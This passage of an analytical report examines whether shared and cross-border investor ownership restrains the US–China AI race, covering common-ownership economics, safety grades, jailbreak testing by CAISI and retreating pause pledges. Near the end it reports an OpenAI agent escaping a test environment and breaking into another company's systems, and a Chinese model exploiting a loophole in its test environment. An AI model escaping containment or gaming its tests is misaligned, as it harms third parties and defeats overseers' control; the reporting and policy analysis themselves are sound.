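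The dispute over audits shows that access to investors can also be used to back such a demand. But private Chinese AI companies now get so little of their funding from Americans that a threat to withdraw it would probably matter little to most of them. Access to American stock exchanges mattered more in 2022, when many large Chinese companies were listed on them. Zhipu and MiniMax chose to list in Hong Kong, where an American threat to delist them has less force.

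Neither government seems to have used its leverage to ask for safer AI. Washington has justified its investment and chip controls mainly by citing China's military use of technology, and Beijing used its power over Manus to keep the company's technology from Meta. This leverage might still become useful for safety if the two governments change their priorities. Losing it would matter most for chips, which are by far Washington's strongest source of leverage.

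#### Self-reliance that is already under way

Farrell and Newman expect governments to protect themselves once others weaponize a network. They say the ZTE ban appears to have made Beijing seriously reconsider its reliance on foreign chips. China's national fund for the chip industry raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. The second round came the year after the ZTE ban, and the third after the first broad controls on AI chips. But Beijing started the fund four years before the ban, so American pressure can't be the only cause.

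A country that finds substitutes for foreign supplies may keep them after the danger has passed. In 2010, during a dispute over islands, China apparently held back rare earths from Japan. Japan invested in an Australian mining company and found ways to use less of the metals, and its dependence on Chinese supplies fell from about 90 percent to about 60 percent over the next decade. Japan kept its new suppliers after China abandoned its export quotas in 2015. Beijing would likewise have little reason to close Chinese chip factories if Washington relaxed its controls.

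Self-reliance has the best evidence of the three possible effects on racing, though most of it is about chips. A rushed programme to build chip factories isn't unsafe racing, because it doesn't require anyone to skip tests of an AI model. The programme could slow Chinese AI for a while if officials press developers to use worse domestic chips. In the longer run, it would give those developers more computing power and weaken any foreign demand that they test more carefully.

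Ending American investment adds little to this effort, because money is much easier to replace than chips. Tencent took over Benchmark's stake in Manus in a single transaction, but Moonshot still depended on Nvidia chips in foreign data centres four years after the first broad chip controls.

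## What shared owners do to competition between companies

An investor who can't threaten a company may still affect how hard it competes. Economists have studied this in industries where the same funds own shares in several rivals. Their studies measured prices and research spending, not safety, but they are the most direct real-world evidence on whether shared owners restrain competitors. The American AI industry provides a second test, because some of its largest companies own stakes in their rivals.

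### How much a manager cares about a rival

The theory assumes that managers try to increase their shareholders' total returns, including what those shareholders earn from rival companies. In the standard formula, which Backus, Conlon and Sinkinson (2020), in *Theory and Measurement of Common Ownership*, set out, a manager maximizes

own profit + κ × rival's profit

A manager ignores the rival's profit when the weight κ is 0 and acts as though the two companies had merged when it is 1. When a rivalry is only about money, κ is 1 minus the enmity in the race model, so a weight of 0.2 corresponds to an enmity of 0.8.

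The weight depends on who owns the companies and who has influence over the manager:

κ = (sum of γ·b) / (sum of γ·a)

For each shareholder, a is its share of the manager's company, b is its share of the rival, and γ is its influence over the manager.

Suppose a fund owns 10 percent of each of two AI developers and influence is proportional to shares. If a founder owns the other 90 percent of the first developer, its manager gives the rival a weight of 0.1²/(0.1² + 0.9²), or about 0.01. If 90 unconnected investors own 1 percent each instead, the weight is 0.1²/(0.1² + 90 × 0.01²), or about 0.53. The same stake raises the weight far more when no other investor has a large one. If the founder holds all the votes, the fund has no influence (γ = 0), so the weight is zero.

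Influence is the hardest part to measure. Most studies assume that it is proportional to shares, and Backus and colleagues say that research on corporate governance offers little guidance on what to assume instead. In *Common Ownership in America*, they applied the formula to the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The average weight between two companies rose from just over 0.2 in 1980 to almost 0.7 in 2017. By then, the formula predicted that more than 10 percent of the companies would be willing to give up their own profits to enrich another company. They considered this effect unrealistically strong and concluded that the assumptions about influence must be incomplete.

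In the two-team race with a maximum ability of 0.5, a weight of 0.7 would cut the risk of disaster from 83 to 48 percent, but the risk stays at 83 percent if managers ignore their diversified shareholders.

The kind of stake matters too. López and Vives (2017), in *Overlapping Ownership, R&D Spillovers, and Antitrust Policy*, derive the weight for three arrangements. With two companies, their formulas give these values:

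| Size of each stake | The companies own shares in each other | Each company's controlling owner has a non-voting stake in the other | The same two owners, but both vote their shares in both companies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 20% | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.47 |

Voting rights nearly double the effect of a 20 percent stake. The earlier race calculations for mutual stakes used a weight of 0.25, which applies when two controlling owners hold the shares. If the companies themselves hold them, mutual 20 percent stakes lower the risk to 79.2 percent instead of 77.8 percent.

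### Air fares

The best-known test, *Anti-Competitive Effects Of Common Ownership* (Azar, Schmalz and Tecu, 2017), uses American airlines because each route is a separate market with public data on fares. When a fund buys shares in one airline, the overlap between owners changes only on the routes that airline flies. This let the researchers compare changes in fares across routes from 2001 to 2014.

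"Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership" found that airline fares on the average route were 3 to 7 percent higher than they would have been under separate ownership. That is a large effect in an industry whose average profit margin was 4 percent in 2015. Passenger numbers fell as shared ownership rose, so the higher fares don't seem to be simply the result of investors buying shares where they expected demand to grow.

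Because fares might affect ownership, Azar and colleagues also studied the 2009 purchase of Barclays Global Investors by BlackRock, a very large fund manager. Airlines made up only a small part of either portfolio, so fares are unlikely to have motivated the purchase. Fares rose more on routes where combining the two portfolios created more overlap in ownership. Using this method, the researchers estimated that shared ownership raised fares by 10 to 12 percent in total, although the purchase itself added only about half a percent.

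A fund that owns shares in competing airlines can weaken competition between them without asking them to raise fares. Azar and colleagues suggest that managers may prefer a "quiet life" and compete hard only when an owner pushes them to. A fund that owns shares in every airline has no reason to push. This seems less likely to slow AI developers, since many are still run by founders who want to win for their own reasons.

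#### The failed replication and the reply

Azar and colleagues measured shared ownership on a route by multiplying the weight each airline gives another by the two airlines' market shares, then adding up the results. If two airlines each have half of a route and give each other a weight of 0.4, the measure is 2 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.2. The measure can therefore change when owners trade shares or when passengers switch airlines.

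Dennis, Schenone and Gerardi (2022), in *Revisiting the Effect of Common Ownership on Pricing in the Airline Industry*, tried to separate the effect of common ownership on fares from that of market shares. The measure of common ownership, which combines ownership data with market shares, still predicted fares when they used made-up ownership and real market shares, but not when they used real ownership and held market shares constant. They concluded that market shares had produced the original result.

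They also objected that Azar and colleagues had assumed shareholders kept full control of bankrupt airlines, when at least one major airline was bankrupt in half of the quarters studied. Changing that assumption greatly weakened the result. They further objected that the result lost statistical significance if shareholders influence managers by threatening to sell their shares rather than by voting.

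In *A Refutation of “Common Ownership Does Not Have Anti-Competitive Effects”* (2022), Azar and colleagues showed that the test with fixed market shares had a flaw. If two airlines each had half of a route and one left, the test set the departed airline's market share to zero but left the other's at 50 percent. Its measure of common ownership then fell to zero even though the airlines' owners had not changed, so the test hadn't held market conditions fixed. Azar and colleagues corrected this by following only pairs of airlines that were both on a route in two consecutive periods. Changes in ownership then predicted fares even more strongly than in the original study.

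The reply is convincing about this test, but it doesn't settle how much control shareholders have over a bankrupt airline or whether they exercise it by voting. Shared ownership probably had some effect on fares, but the size of that effect is uncertain.

#### Owners of the whole economy

Azar later changed his view of which owners matter. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street are the three largest managers of index funds, which buy shares in every company on a list. *Revisiting the Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (Azar and Vives, 2025) finds that shared ownership by these three is associated with lower fares overall, while shared ownership by other investors is associated with higher fares.

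This is because an index fund also owns the airlines' customers. High fares help its airlines but hurt its hotels and every company that sends staff on business trips. In the model Azar and Vives use, an airline with a quarter of its market and no shared owners keeps about 8 percent of the fare as a margin over cost, given a plausible figure for how readily customers switch to other goods. If the airline gives its rivals' profits 0.4 times the weight of its own, the margin rises to about 18 percent. If it also gives the profits of companies in all other industries that same weight, the margin falls to 5 percent, which is lower than with no shared owners.

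Index funds own shares in AI developers, their chip suppliers and their customers. If the funds care about the total value of these holdings, they may want AI to be cheap and to improve quickly. Adding index funds to a developer's shareholders could therefore encourage it to move faster, even if the funds also own shares in its rivals.

### Research spending

Fares are weak evidence of how fast companies develop new technology. López and Vives show that shared ownership has two opposite effects on research. A company that improves its product takes customers from rivals, which gives owners with shares in both a reason to want less research. But rivals also learn from the research, and if it helps them enough, shared owners want more of it.

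In López and Vives's model of n companies, research lowers production costs. If demand falls in a straight line as prices rise, shared ownership raises research spending when more than 1/(n + 1) of the benefit of each company's research spills over to each rival. That threshold is 33 percent with two companies and 17 percent with five. López and Vives cite spillover estimates that average 40 to 50 percent across industries, though the figure varies widely.

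The effect of shared ownership on innovation varies among real companies, as this theory would suggest. In their paper *Innovation*, Antón, Ederer and colleagues (2024) studied about 31,000 yearly observations of listed American companies of all kinds. They used patents to measure how similar companies' technologies were and annual reports to measure how similar their products were. More shared ownership was associated with more innovation in about half of the companies and less in the other half. It tended to be associated with more innovation when companies used similar technology and less when they sold similar products, so the average effect was close to zero.

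Antón and colleagues also used the BlackRock purchase to test whether shared ownership affects innovation. They found limited evidence that it increased the number and value of patents, but none that it changed research spending. They found no robust evidence that it reduced innovation among companies that sell competing products.

AI developers use similar technology and sell similar products, so the two effects work against each other. In this study, IBM and Apple were also similar in both respects, while IBM and Intel used similar technology but sold different products. If AI developers learn enough from each other's published methods and released models, shared ownership could raise their research spending and speed up the race.

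The same theory is more encouraging about safety research. A published method for detecting deceptive models helps every developer and takes few customers from any of them, so a shared owner should want more of this research than a separate owner would. Rivals learn much less from a company's tests of its own model before release. A shared owner might still want those tests, because an accident at one company can hurt the others through new regulation or lost public trust.

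Venture capital investors can restrain competition in a different way. Antón and colleagues describe a 2022 study of drug start-ups by Li and colleagues, in which investors that owned several rivals tended to withhold money from those that had fallen behind and steer them towards other projects. In the basic race model, slowing the follower makes the winner safer. But these investors controlled funding that the start-ups still needed, and an owner of existing shares has no such control.

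### Shared owners in American AI

Amazon owned 14.6 percent of Anthropic and Google 13.4 percent when Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*. At the offer price, those stakes were worth about $161 billion and $147 billion. Both companies also sell AI models that compete with Anthropic's. Microsoft and Nvidia bought shares in a private sale that accompanied the offering. The other leading developers have some of the same investors:

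| Investor | Stake in Anthropic | Stake in OpenAI | Stake in xAI, which SpaceX bought in February 2026 | Its own models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | 14.6% | Agreed in February 2026 to invest up to $50 billion | None known | Nova |
| Google | 13.4% | None known | About 6% of SpaceX before the purchase | Gemini |
| Microsoft | Bought shares in November 2026 | About 27% in October 2025 | None known | MAI |
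| Nvidia | Bought shares in November 2026 | Agreed in February 2026 to invest $30 billion | Invested before the purchase | Nemotron |

Vanguard, BlackRock and State Street manage money for many of these investors. Together they hold roughly a fifth of Microsoft and of Nvidia, and somewhat less of Amazon and of Google's parent, Alphabet. Alphabet's founders hold about half of its votes, so the three firms have less influence there than their stakes would normally give them.

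These ties are much closer than any between American and Chinese AI developers, yet the American companies compete intensely for customers, staff and computing power. This is weaker evidence against the restraint claim than it first appears, because the theory predicts only a small effect here. Google's stake should make Google give Anthropic's profits a weight of 0.134, which means an enmity of 0.866. In the race model, with Anthropic leading Google by 0.3, this raises Anthropic's safety from 0.30 to about 0.35. If Google leads, its stake makes no difference, because only the runner-up's stake matters in that model.

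#### Stakes without votes

All of Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic are non-voting. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a trust whose members have no financial interest in the company can elect most of its directors. On other matters, a single share held by the founders' company carries 50.1 percent of the votes. Under the formula, Amazon therefore has zero influence over Anthropic's managers, so its holdings in OpenAI give Anthropic no reason to compete less hard with OpenAI.

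But an investor can be powerful without votes. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no board seat. Within three days it offered jobs to Altman and any staff who wanted to follow him, and most of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave. Altman returned that week, and most of the board was replaced. Microsoft's influence came from its money, its computers and its ability to hire the staff. Microsoft could presumably use that influence to ask for more testing.

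#### Investors who sell the computers

Some shared owners earn money from the race. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell Anthropic's models to their cloud customers and keep a fee. These sales made up about 44 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Lichtenberg. Nvidia, which sells chips to almost every developer, benefits when they all train larger models.

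Anthropic owes Google and Amazon these minimum sums, which average about $2.3 billion a month, whether or not it uses the computers. If it paused training for two months, it would still owe about $4.6 billion. It could use the machines to run safety tests or serve more customers, but it would gain little financially from leaving them idle. The contracts therefore make slowing down more expensive, though they don't prevent more testing.

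A fund that owns two airlines earns more when they stop competing for passengers, but a company that owns part of two AI developers and sells computing power to both may earn more when they try to outspend each other.

#### Antitrust law

An owner that wanted two developers to slow down would also have to consider antitrust law. According to López and Vives, American law makes an exception for people who buy shares "solely for investment". An investor that asked rivals to delay their products might lose this protection, and an agreement between the developers to slow down could look like an illegal restriction of output.

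Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that the mere possibility of an antitrust case may deter developers from working together on safety. In 2024 the American authorities withdrew their guidance on acceptable cooperation between competitors, so Felstead wants new guidance or legislation. The legal risk depends on the kind of cooperation. Sharing a testing method restricts competition much less than agreeing to delay a release, and OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 and published the findings. Antitrust law may help explain why shared owners haven't arranged a joint pause, but it doesn't explain why they haven't pressed each company separately for better tests.

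#### No comparison group

Nobody knows how these companies would behave without shared owners. Google might have spent more on Gemini if it didn't own part of Anthropic. The airline researchers could compare thousands of routes over 14 years, but there are only a few leading AI developers, and they all compete in much the same market. Investments like Google's also grew as the technology improved and the race intensified, so their effect is hard to isolate. The American case shows that such stakes don't stop a race, but they could restrain it modestly without anyone being able to detect it.

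### Do investors want speed or safety?

Investors have often put money and growth ahead of arrangements meant to protect the public. SoftBank's 2025 agreement to invest in OpenAI allowed it to cut the planned $40 billion to $20 billion if OpenAI didn't restructure by the end of the year. OpenAI had a non-profit parent and a cap on investors' returns, and the restructuring removed the cap. SoftBank was pressing for higher returns and did not demand that OpenAI skip tests, but removing the cap also gave investors more to gain if OpenAI won the race.

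Some investors have wanted more caution. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has long worried about AI, invested early in DeepMind, which Google later bought, and led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. He was a shared owner who preferred safety. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking all developers to pause training their most powerful systems for six months. None of the leading developers announced a pause.

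Shareholders of large listed companies have mostly asked for information. In December 2023, about 21 percent of votes at Microsoft's annual meeting supported a request for a report on misinformation from AI. Two months later, a request that Apple report on its use of AI and its ethical guidelines got about 37 percent. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which owns shares in most large technology companies, supported the Apple proposal. Both proposals failed, and neither would have required longer testing before release.

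Diversified owners have had more success on climate change. Azar and Vives cite Condon (2020), which shows that shared owners persuaded oil companies to adopt targets for cutting carbon emissions. An oil company has little reason to count the harm its emissions do to others, but a fund that also owns farms, insurers and coastal property bears some of that harm. A fund that owns shares in most of the stock market should want to avoid an AI catastrophe for the same reason.

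An owner of the whole economy takes into account more of both the harm and the benefit of faster AI than a single developer does. Whether it should support an early release depends on which is larger. Suppose a fund holds $10 trillion in shares, of which $300 billion is in AI companies. An early release would raise the value of the AI companies by 2 percent, or $6 billion, but would add one percentage point to the chance of an accident that wipes out a fifth of the whole portfolio, an expected loss of $20 billion. The fund should oppose the release. But if faster AI also made the fund's other companies 0.2 percent more valuable, the fund would gain another $19 billion or so and should support the release.

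#### Warnings in listing documents

Anthropic warned investors about catastrophic risks in unusual detail before it sold shares to the public. Risk factors took up 93 of the 335 pages of its filing, compared with 38 of more than 250 for SpaceX, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts the section at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta's. Anthropic warned that models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place, and that a serious incident at another developer could harm its business.

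These warnings don't show that Anthropic's investors want caution. Companies disclose risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, and investors still bought more than $80 billion of shares. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing has much less about the risks to everyone else. That is because its purpose is to tell buyers how they might lose money. Someone who buys $1,000 of shares can lose at most $1,000, however much the company harms other people.

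Investors have financial reasons to avoid some accidents. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst, Rolfes, treats AI agent failures as a business risk that could bring lawsuits, tighter regulation and lost customer trust. But Rolfes also lists slower deployment among the costs. An investor who thinks this way would pay for tests that prevent an expensive accident but might resist a long delay to reduce a small chance of catastrophe.

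Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the public good. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that this duty could make some investors pay less for the stock. If so, those investors expect Anthropic's commitment to safety to reduce their returns. Amazon and Google lack votes, so they cannot insist on either caution or speed. If most investors prefer speed, their inability to insist on it may matter more than their inability to insist on caution.

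### Owners on both sides of a hostile border

Shared ownership would probably restrain American and Chinese developers less than it restrains airlines, even if governments allowed more of it, partly because investors usually own more at home. Suppose that a fund owns 8 percent of an American developer, 8 percent of an American rival and 2 percent of a Chinese one, and that 92 small investors own the rest of the first developer. If influence is proportional to shares, the first developer's managers give the American rival a weight of about 0.41 and the Chinese rival about 0.10. Current rules mostly allow cross-border investment only if it carries no special influence, which would reduce the Chinese rival's weight further.

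The "quiet life" mechanism is also weaker when governments are involved, because even if a fund leaves managers alone, officials in Washington and Beijing still push them to beat the other country. The same is true for the few third-country funds that own developers in both countries.

Large stakes between US and Chinese companies can reduce commercial rivalry, as the ride-hailing industry shows. Uber and its Chinese competitor Didi spent heavily on subsidies to win customers in China. That contest ended in August 2016, when Uber gave Didi its Chinese business in return for about 18 percent of Didi's profits and about 6 percent of its votes, and Didi invested $1 billion in Uber. SoftBank later bought large stakes in several ride-hailing rivals and, as Antón and colleagues describe, used its influence to reduce competition between them.

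Uber stopped competing in China because leaving the market was part of the deal, not because it owned a stake in Didi. The shares were its payment for leaving. An AI developer can't leave the race in one country as easily, because a more capable model is useful everywhere and each government wants its own. The shares were also vulnerable to politics. Days after Didi listed in New York in 2021, Chinese regulators began investigating it and removed its app from Chinese app stores. Didi lost most of its market value and left the exchange the following year, and Uber had too few votes to do much about it.

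## Safety practice in US and Chinese AI companies

If foreign shareholders made AI developers more careful, safety practice should have worsened as those shareholders left, most of all at the companies that lost the most foreign money. We can look for that pattern because several groups now grade, count or test what developers do about safety. Most of this evidence is about what companies publish, much less is about how their models behave, and almost none is about how much work goes into testing.

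### Grades for nine companies

The broadest comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). The institute, an American nonprofit, organized the 2023 open letter that asked developers to pause, so it has its own view of how fast they should go. But seven outside experts gave the grades, using evidence the institute had gathered by 3 June 2026 from public documents and a questionnaire. The evidence covered 37 indicators in six areas. The institute averaged the experts' grades, which ran from F (0) to A+ (4.3).

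No company got more than a C+. Anthropic came first with 2.66, followed by OpenAI (2.28), Google DeepMind (2.01) and Meta (1.32). Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) got 0.88 and Alibaba's cloud division 0.87, both ahead of the American developer xAI (0.65). DeepSeek got 0.47, and the French company Mistral came last with 0.33.

Converting the letter grades to numbers and averaging them by country shows where the American lead comes from:

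| Area | Five American companies | Three Chinese companies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Information sharing | 2.20 | 0.90 |
| Safety frameworks | 1.94 | 0.47 |
| Risk assessment | 1.78 | 0 |
| Governance and accountability | 1.60 | 0.23 |
| Current harms | 1.48 | 1.37 |
| Existential safety (plans for controlling very powerful AI) | 0.72 | 0 |

The American and Chinese companies scored nearly the same on current harms, the area that depends most on how models behave and least on company documents. Z.ai's and Alibaba's models did fairly well on safety benchmarks. The experts also lowered American companies' scores because of lawsuits over suicides and other documented harm, and a company with more users has more chances to cause such harm.

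In the other areas, a low grade can mean that a company does little or publishes little, and the institute acknowledges that it often can't tell which. Z.ai was the only Chinese company to answer the questionnaire.

Two American companies (OpenAI and xAI) and two Chinese companies (Z.ai and DeepSeek) received lower overall grades in July 2026 than in December 2025. The institute added indicators on safety incidents and military use between those dates, which may explain part of the drop.

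#### Published frameworks

In a frontier safety framework, an AI developer says which dangerous abilities it will test its models for and what it will do if it finds them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 12 companies that had published one by late 2025, none of them Chinese. At an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, Z.ai promised a framework, and MiniMax later made the same promise. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found that no Chinese signatory had kept the promise, though compliance was patchy elsewhere too. According to the Future of Life Institute, Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek still had not published a framework by mid-2026.

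### Publishing tests and passing them

SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, looked for published safety results for 857 models that nine large Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. Antipov (2026), in *Дешевле, злее и без соплей*, a Russian summary of the count, gives these figures:

- Nine models, or 1.1 percent, had safety results when they came out.
- Thirty-one, or 3.6 percent, had results at some point. For 16 of these the results came after release, with a median delay of 42 days.
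- Only three documents covered a model's ability to help with cyberattacks or biological threats.

These numbers are very low, but they measure how often companies publish safety test results. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) notes that companies could have tested privately, so a model without published results wasn't necessarily untested. The count also leaves out American developers, so it doesn't show how much the two countries differ.

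#### Tests by the American government

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests how Chinese models behave. Part of its job is to advance American leadership in AI, so it has a stake in the results. However, it publishes its methods in some detail.

A 2025 evaluation tested three DeepSeek models and four American ones with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, the DeepSeek models gave detailed answers to harmful requests in 95 to 100 percent of these tests, and the American models did so in 5 to 12 percent.

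A later Chinese model did better. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model refused most openly malicious hacking requests, even when the testers used the best of 30 public jailbreaks. None of 31 public hijacking attacks got it to follow an attacker's instructions hidden in an email or document. But it never refused in ten tasks that involved building a working attack on software. It also answered sensitive biology questions much more often than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese models.

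CAISI ran a downloaded copy of GLM-5.2, while the American models had their developers' extra filters switched on. This fairly compares what the public can access, but it is a less fair test of how carefully each company trained its model.

#### Tests from inside China

Chinese testers have also found weak safeguards. One state-affiliated think tank concluded that most coding models did too little to prevent their use in cyberattacks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*.

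Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, runs its own tests on models from 15 developers in several countries. In its first round, in 2025, 40 percent of the models scored above 80 out of 100 for safeguards and 20 percent scored below 60. Only Anthropic's and OpenAI's main model families stayed above 80 throughout. Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving, while safety against loss of control was stagnating. In August it reported that Concordia AI's risk indices had risen severalfold. Those indices combine a model's abilities with its safeguards, so they can rise because models have become more capable, even if developers are as careful as before.

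### Safety practice as investment fell

| Period | Investment | Safety practice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2021–22 | Most foreign venture capital leaves China | No developer has yet published a frontier safety framework |
| August–September 2023 | President Biden orders limits on American investment in Chinese AI | Anthropic publishes the first framework |
| May 2024–January 2025 | The Treasury's rules take effect | Sixteen companies promise frameworks in Seoul, and 17 Chinese companies make separate safety commitments |
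| Rest of 2025 | Americans supply under 2 percent of Chinese start-up funding, and Congress puts the rules into law | The number of companies with frameworks more than doubles |
| First half of 2026 | China orders Meta to give up Manus | By June, four American developers have weakened their pledges to pause |
| August–November 2026 | The Treasury proposes a ban on private investment in any Chinese AI developer | Z.ai delays an open release for safety reasons, and Chinese warnings about loss of control get stronger |

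The figure for 2025 comes from the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), and China Daily mentions the 17 Chinese companies.

Safety practice has not consistently followed investment. Most of the foreign money had left before any developer published a safety framework, so by that measure practice improved after the investors left. If the comparison starts in 2025 and covers only pledges to pause, practice appears to have worsened. Neither trend is much evidence of how investors affect safety, because ChatGPT, several government summits and new laws all arrived in the same years.

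The clearest sign of greater care is the Chinese entry for August 2026, when Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3, the files needed to run the model. A Concordia researcher quoted in ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) believed this was the first time a Chinese developer had publicly given safety as a reason for such a delay. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that the weights were available by 22 October, so the delay lasted about two months.

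### Which rivals do developers blame?

The best-documented cases of shortened testing come from American companies worried about other American companies. OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, one day before Google's annual developer conference. The *Washington Post* reported that OpenAI's safety team had to fit the main tests into about a week, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported that executives wanted to get ahead of Google. OpenAI said the launch had been stressful but denied cutting corners.

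In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving some testers less than a week with a new model, whereas testers had six months with GPT-4. People familiar with the matter blamed competition, and the newspaper named Meta, Google and xAI as the rivals. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work faster. In 2023, after ChatGPT alarmed its management, Google released its chatbot Bard over objections from staff who had tried it.

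Chinese competition has also made American developers hurry. When DeepSeek's R1 attracted worldwide attention in January 2025, OpenAI's Sam Altman said the company would bring forward some releases. That is evidence of haste, but there is no public record that OpenAI dropped particular tests because of DeepSeek. DeepSeek put pressure on its Chinese rivals too. Alibaba released a new model on January 29, the first day of the Lunar New Year, when most of China is on holiday.

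Some Chinese developers do name American rivals. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who expects AI to take over his speciality within a year. Liu keeps working on AI because he thinks other companies would build the same models anyway, and because he doesn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share the best AI widely. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Eric Xu, a chairman of Huawei, wondered whether Chinese models were advanced enough to pose the risks that Americans were discussing. Xu suggested that Chinese developers might need to speed up to "feel the risks" themselves, but neither he nor Liu described skipping a test.

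The lack of Chinese cases doesn't mean that Chinese developers are more careful about safety. American staff talk to reporters much more freely, so we would probably hear about a rushed launch in San Francisco but not one in Hangzhou.

#### Pledges that depend on competitors

The weakened pledges to pause are a more formal example. Anthropic had committed to pausing if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities, but it now promises only to consider a pause, depending partly on what competitors do. OpenAI's framework lets it adjust its requirements in response to competitors' behaviour, and Google DeepMind and Meta have also retreated from safety pledges. One of the Future of Life Institute's experts thought Anthropic's retreat had undermined frameworks at every company. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) adds that these voluntary commitments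 began to erode before governments had a durable replacement.

These conditions make the race-to-the-bottom logic that Askell and colleagues describe part of company policy. They would apply equally to a careless rival in California or Beijing, so closer financial ties with China would remove only some of the reasons for using them.

### The China race as an argument against regulation

American companies also cite China when they oppose safety rules. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces this argument to at least 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg told the US Senate that limits on technologies such as facial recognition would leave America behind Chinese competitors. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a California bill, SB 1047, would "let China take the lead on AI". The bill would have required developers to test their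 most powerful models before release. In its comments on President Trump's AI plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in support of every proposal, including looser copyright rules.

The article argues that this race is partly imaginary. China's main AI strategy is about spreading AI through the economy and doesn't mention AGI, and Beijing hasn't gathered the country's computing power into one project, as a serious national attempt to build AGI would require. (Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, has long supported work on AI risk, so the publication isn't a neutral observer of debates over regulation.)

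The reply is that Chinese competition is real, regardless of who benefits from pointing it out. CAISI judged Z.ai's GLM-5.2 about as capable as an OpenAI model released six months earlier. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Z.ai wants its next model to be "fully self-training". A country's companies can aim for AGI even if its government has modest plans for AI.

Even in a close race, a testing rule isn't necessarily a bad idea, because how much it slows a developer depends heavily on how the company organizes its work. Suppose an American developer is six months ahead of a Chinese rival that doesn't test, and a new rule adds two months of testing to each model. If the American engineers start on the next model while the tests run, each release comes out two months later than it would have, but the delays don't add up because research continues. If all work stops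 during the tests, the lead disappears after three models.

The argument also hasn't always succeeded. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, citing mainly other reasons, but the next year the state passed a law that requires large developers to publish safety frameworks. New York and Illinois have since passed their own laws.

Talk of a race may still make both sides less careful. Xiao argues in *Beyond the AI Race* that it makes speed the priority and turns sharing information about risks into a political problem. The American plan, released shortly before a 2025 conference in Shanghai, opened by declaring a race for global dominance. Transformer reports that one Chinese participant at the conference said this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety measures.

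Decoupling might strengthen this rhetoric by leaving fewer investors with money in China, and thus fewer with a reason to argue against the rhetoric in Washington. However, Zuckerberg made his argument in 2018, before most American investors had left China, and their investments didn't prevent it from catching on.

### Chinese warnings about losing control

Chinese officials and researchers became more openly worried about advanced AI in the autumn of 2026. In September, a national standards committee published the third version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework. Thorbecke reports that it warns of a "self-accelerating trend" in AI and treats the possibility of this escaping human control as a serious concern. According to Antipov, it also covers models that deceive their testers or break out of closed test environments, but sets no binding limits for the most powerful models.

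In mid-November *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, the essay doesn't call for slowing down, and some readers take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

The warnings are a change of tone. Not long before, the state-affiliated think tank that tested coding models had ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely to happen soon. Even in September 2026, CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) described Chinese policymakers as mostly seeing AI as powerful but governable.

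Incidents probably contributed. In July, one of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. An American security firm found that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, had exploited a loophole in its test environment. By December, Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, thought it was becoming harder for the Chinese industry to treat safety as secondary.

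Greater worry hasn't led either government to accept a slower pace. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a coordinated slowdown in September, China's foreign ministry called the idea "fearmongering", and Trump called efforts to constrain AI a "sick conspiracy". The two governments did agree that month on a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Lee (2026) in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*.

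Chinese concern about AI safety grew after most American investors had left, which fits poorly with the claim that American investment encourages restraint. The concern seems to have spread through news, research papers and official meetings, none of which require owning shares.

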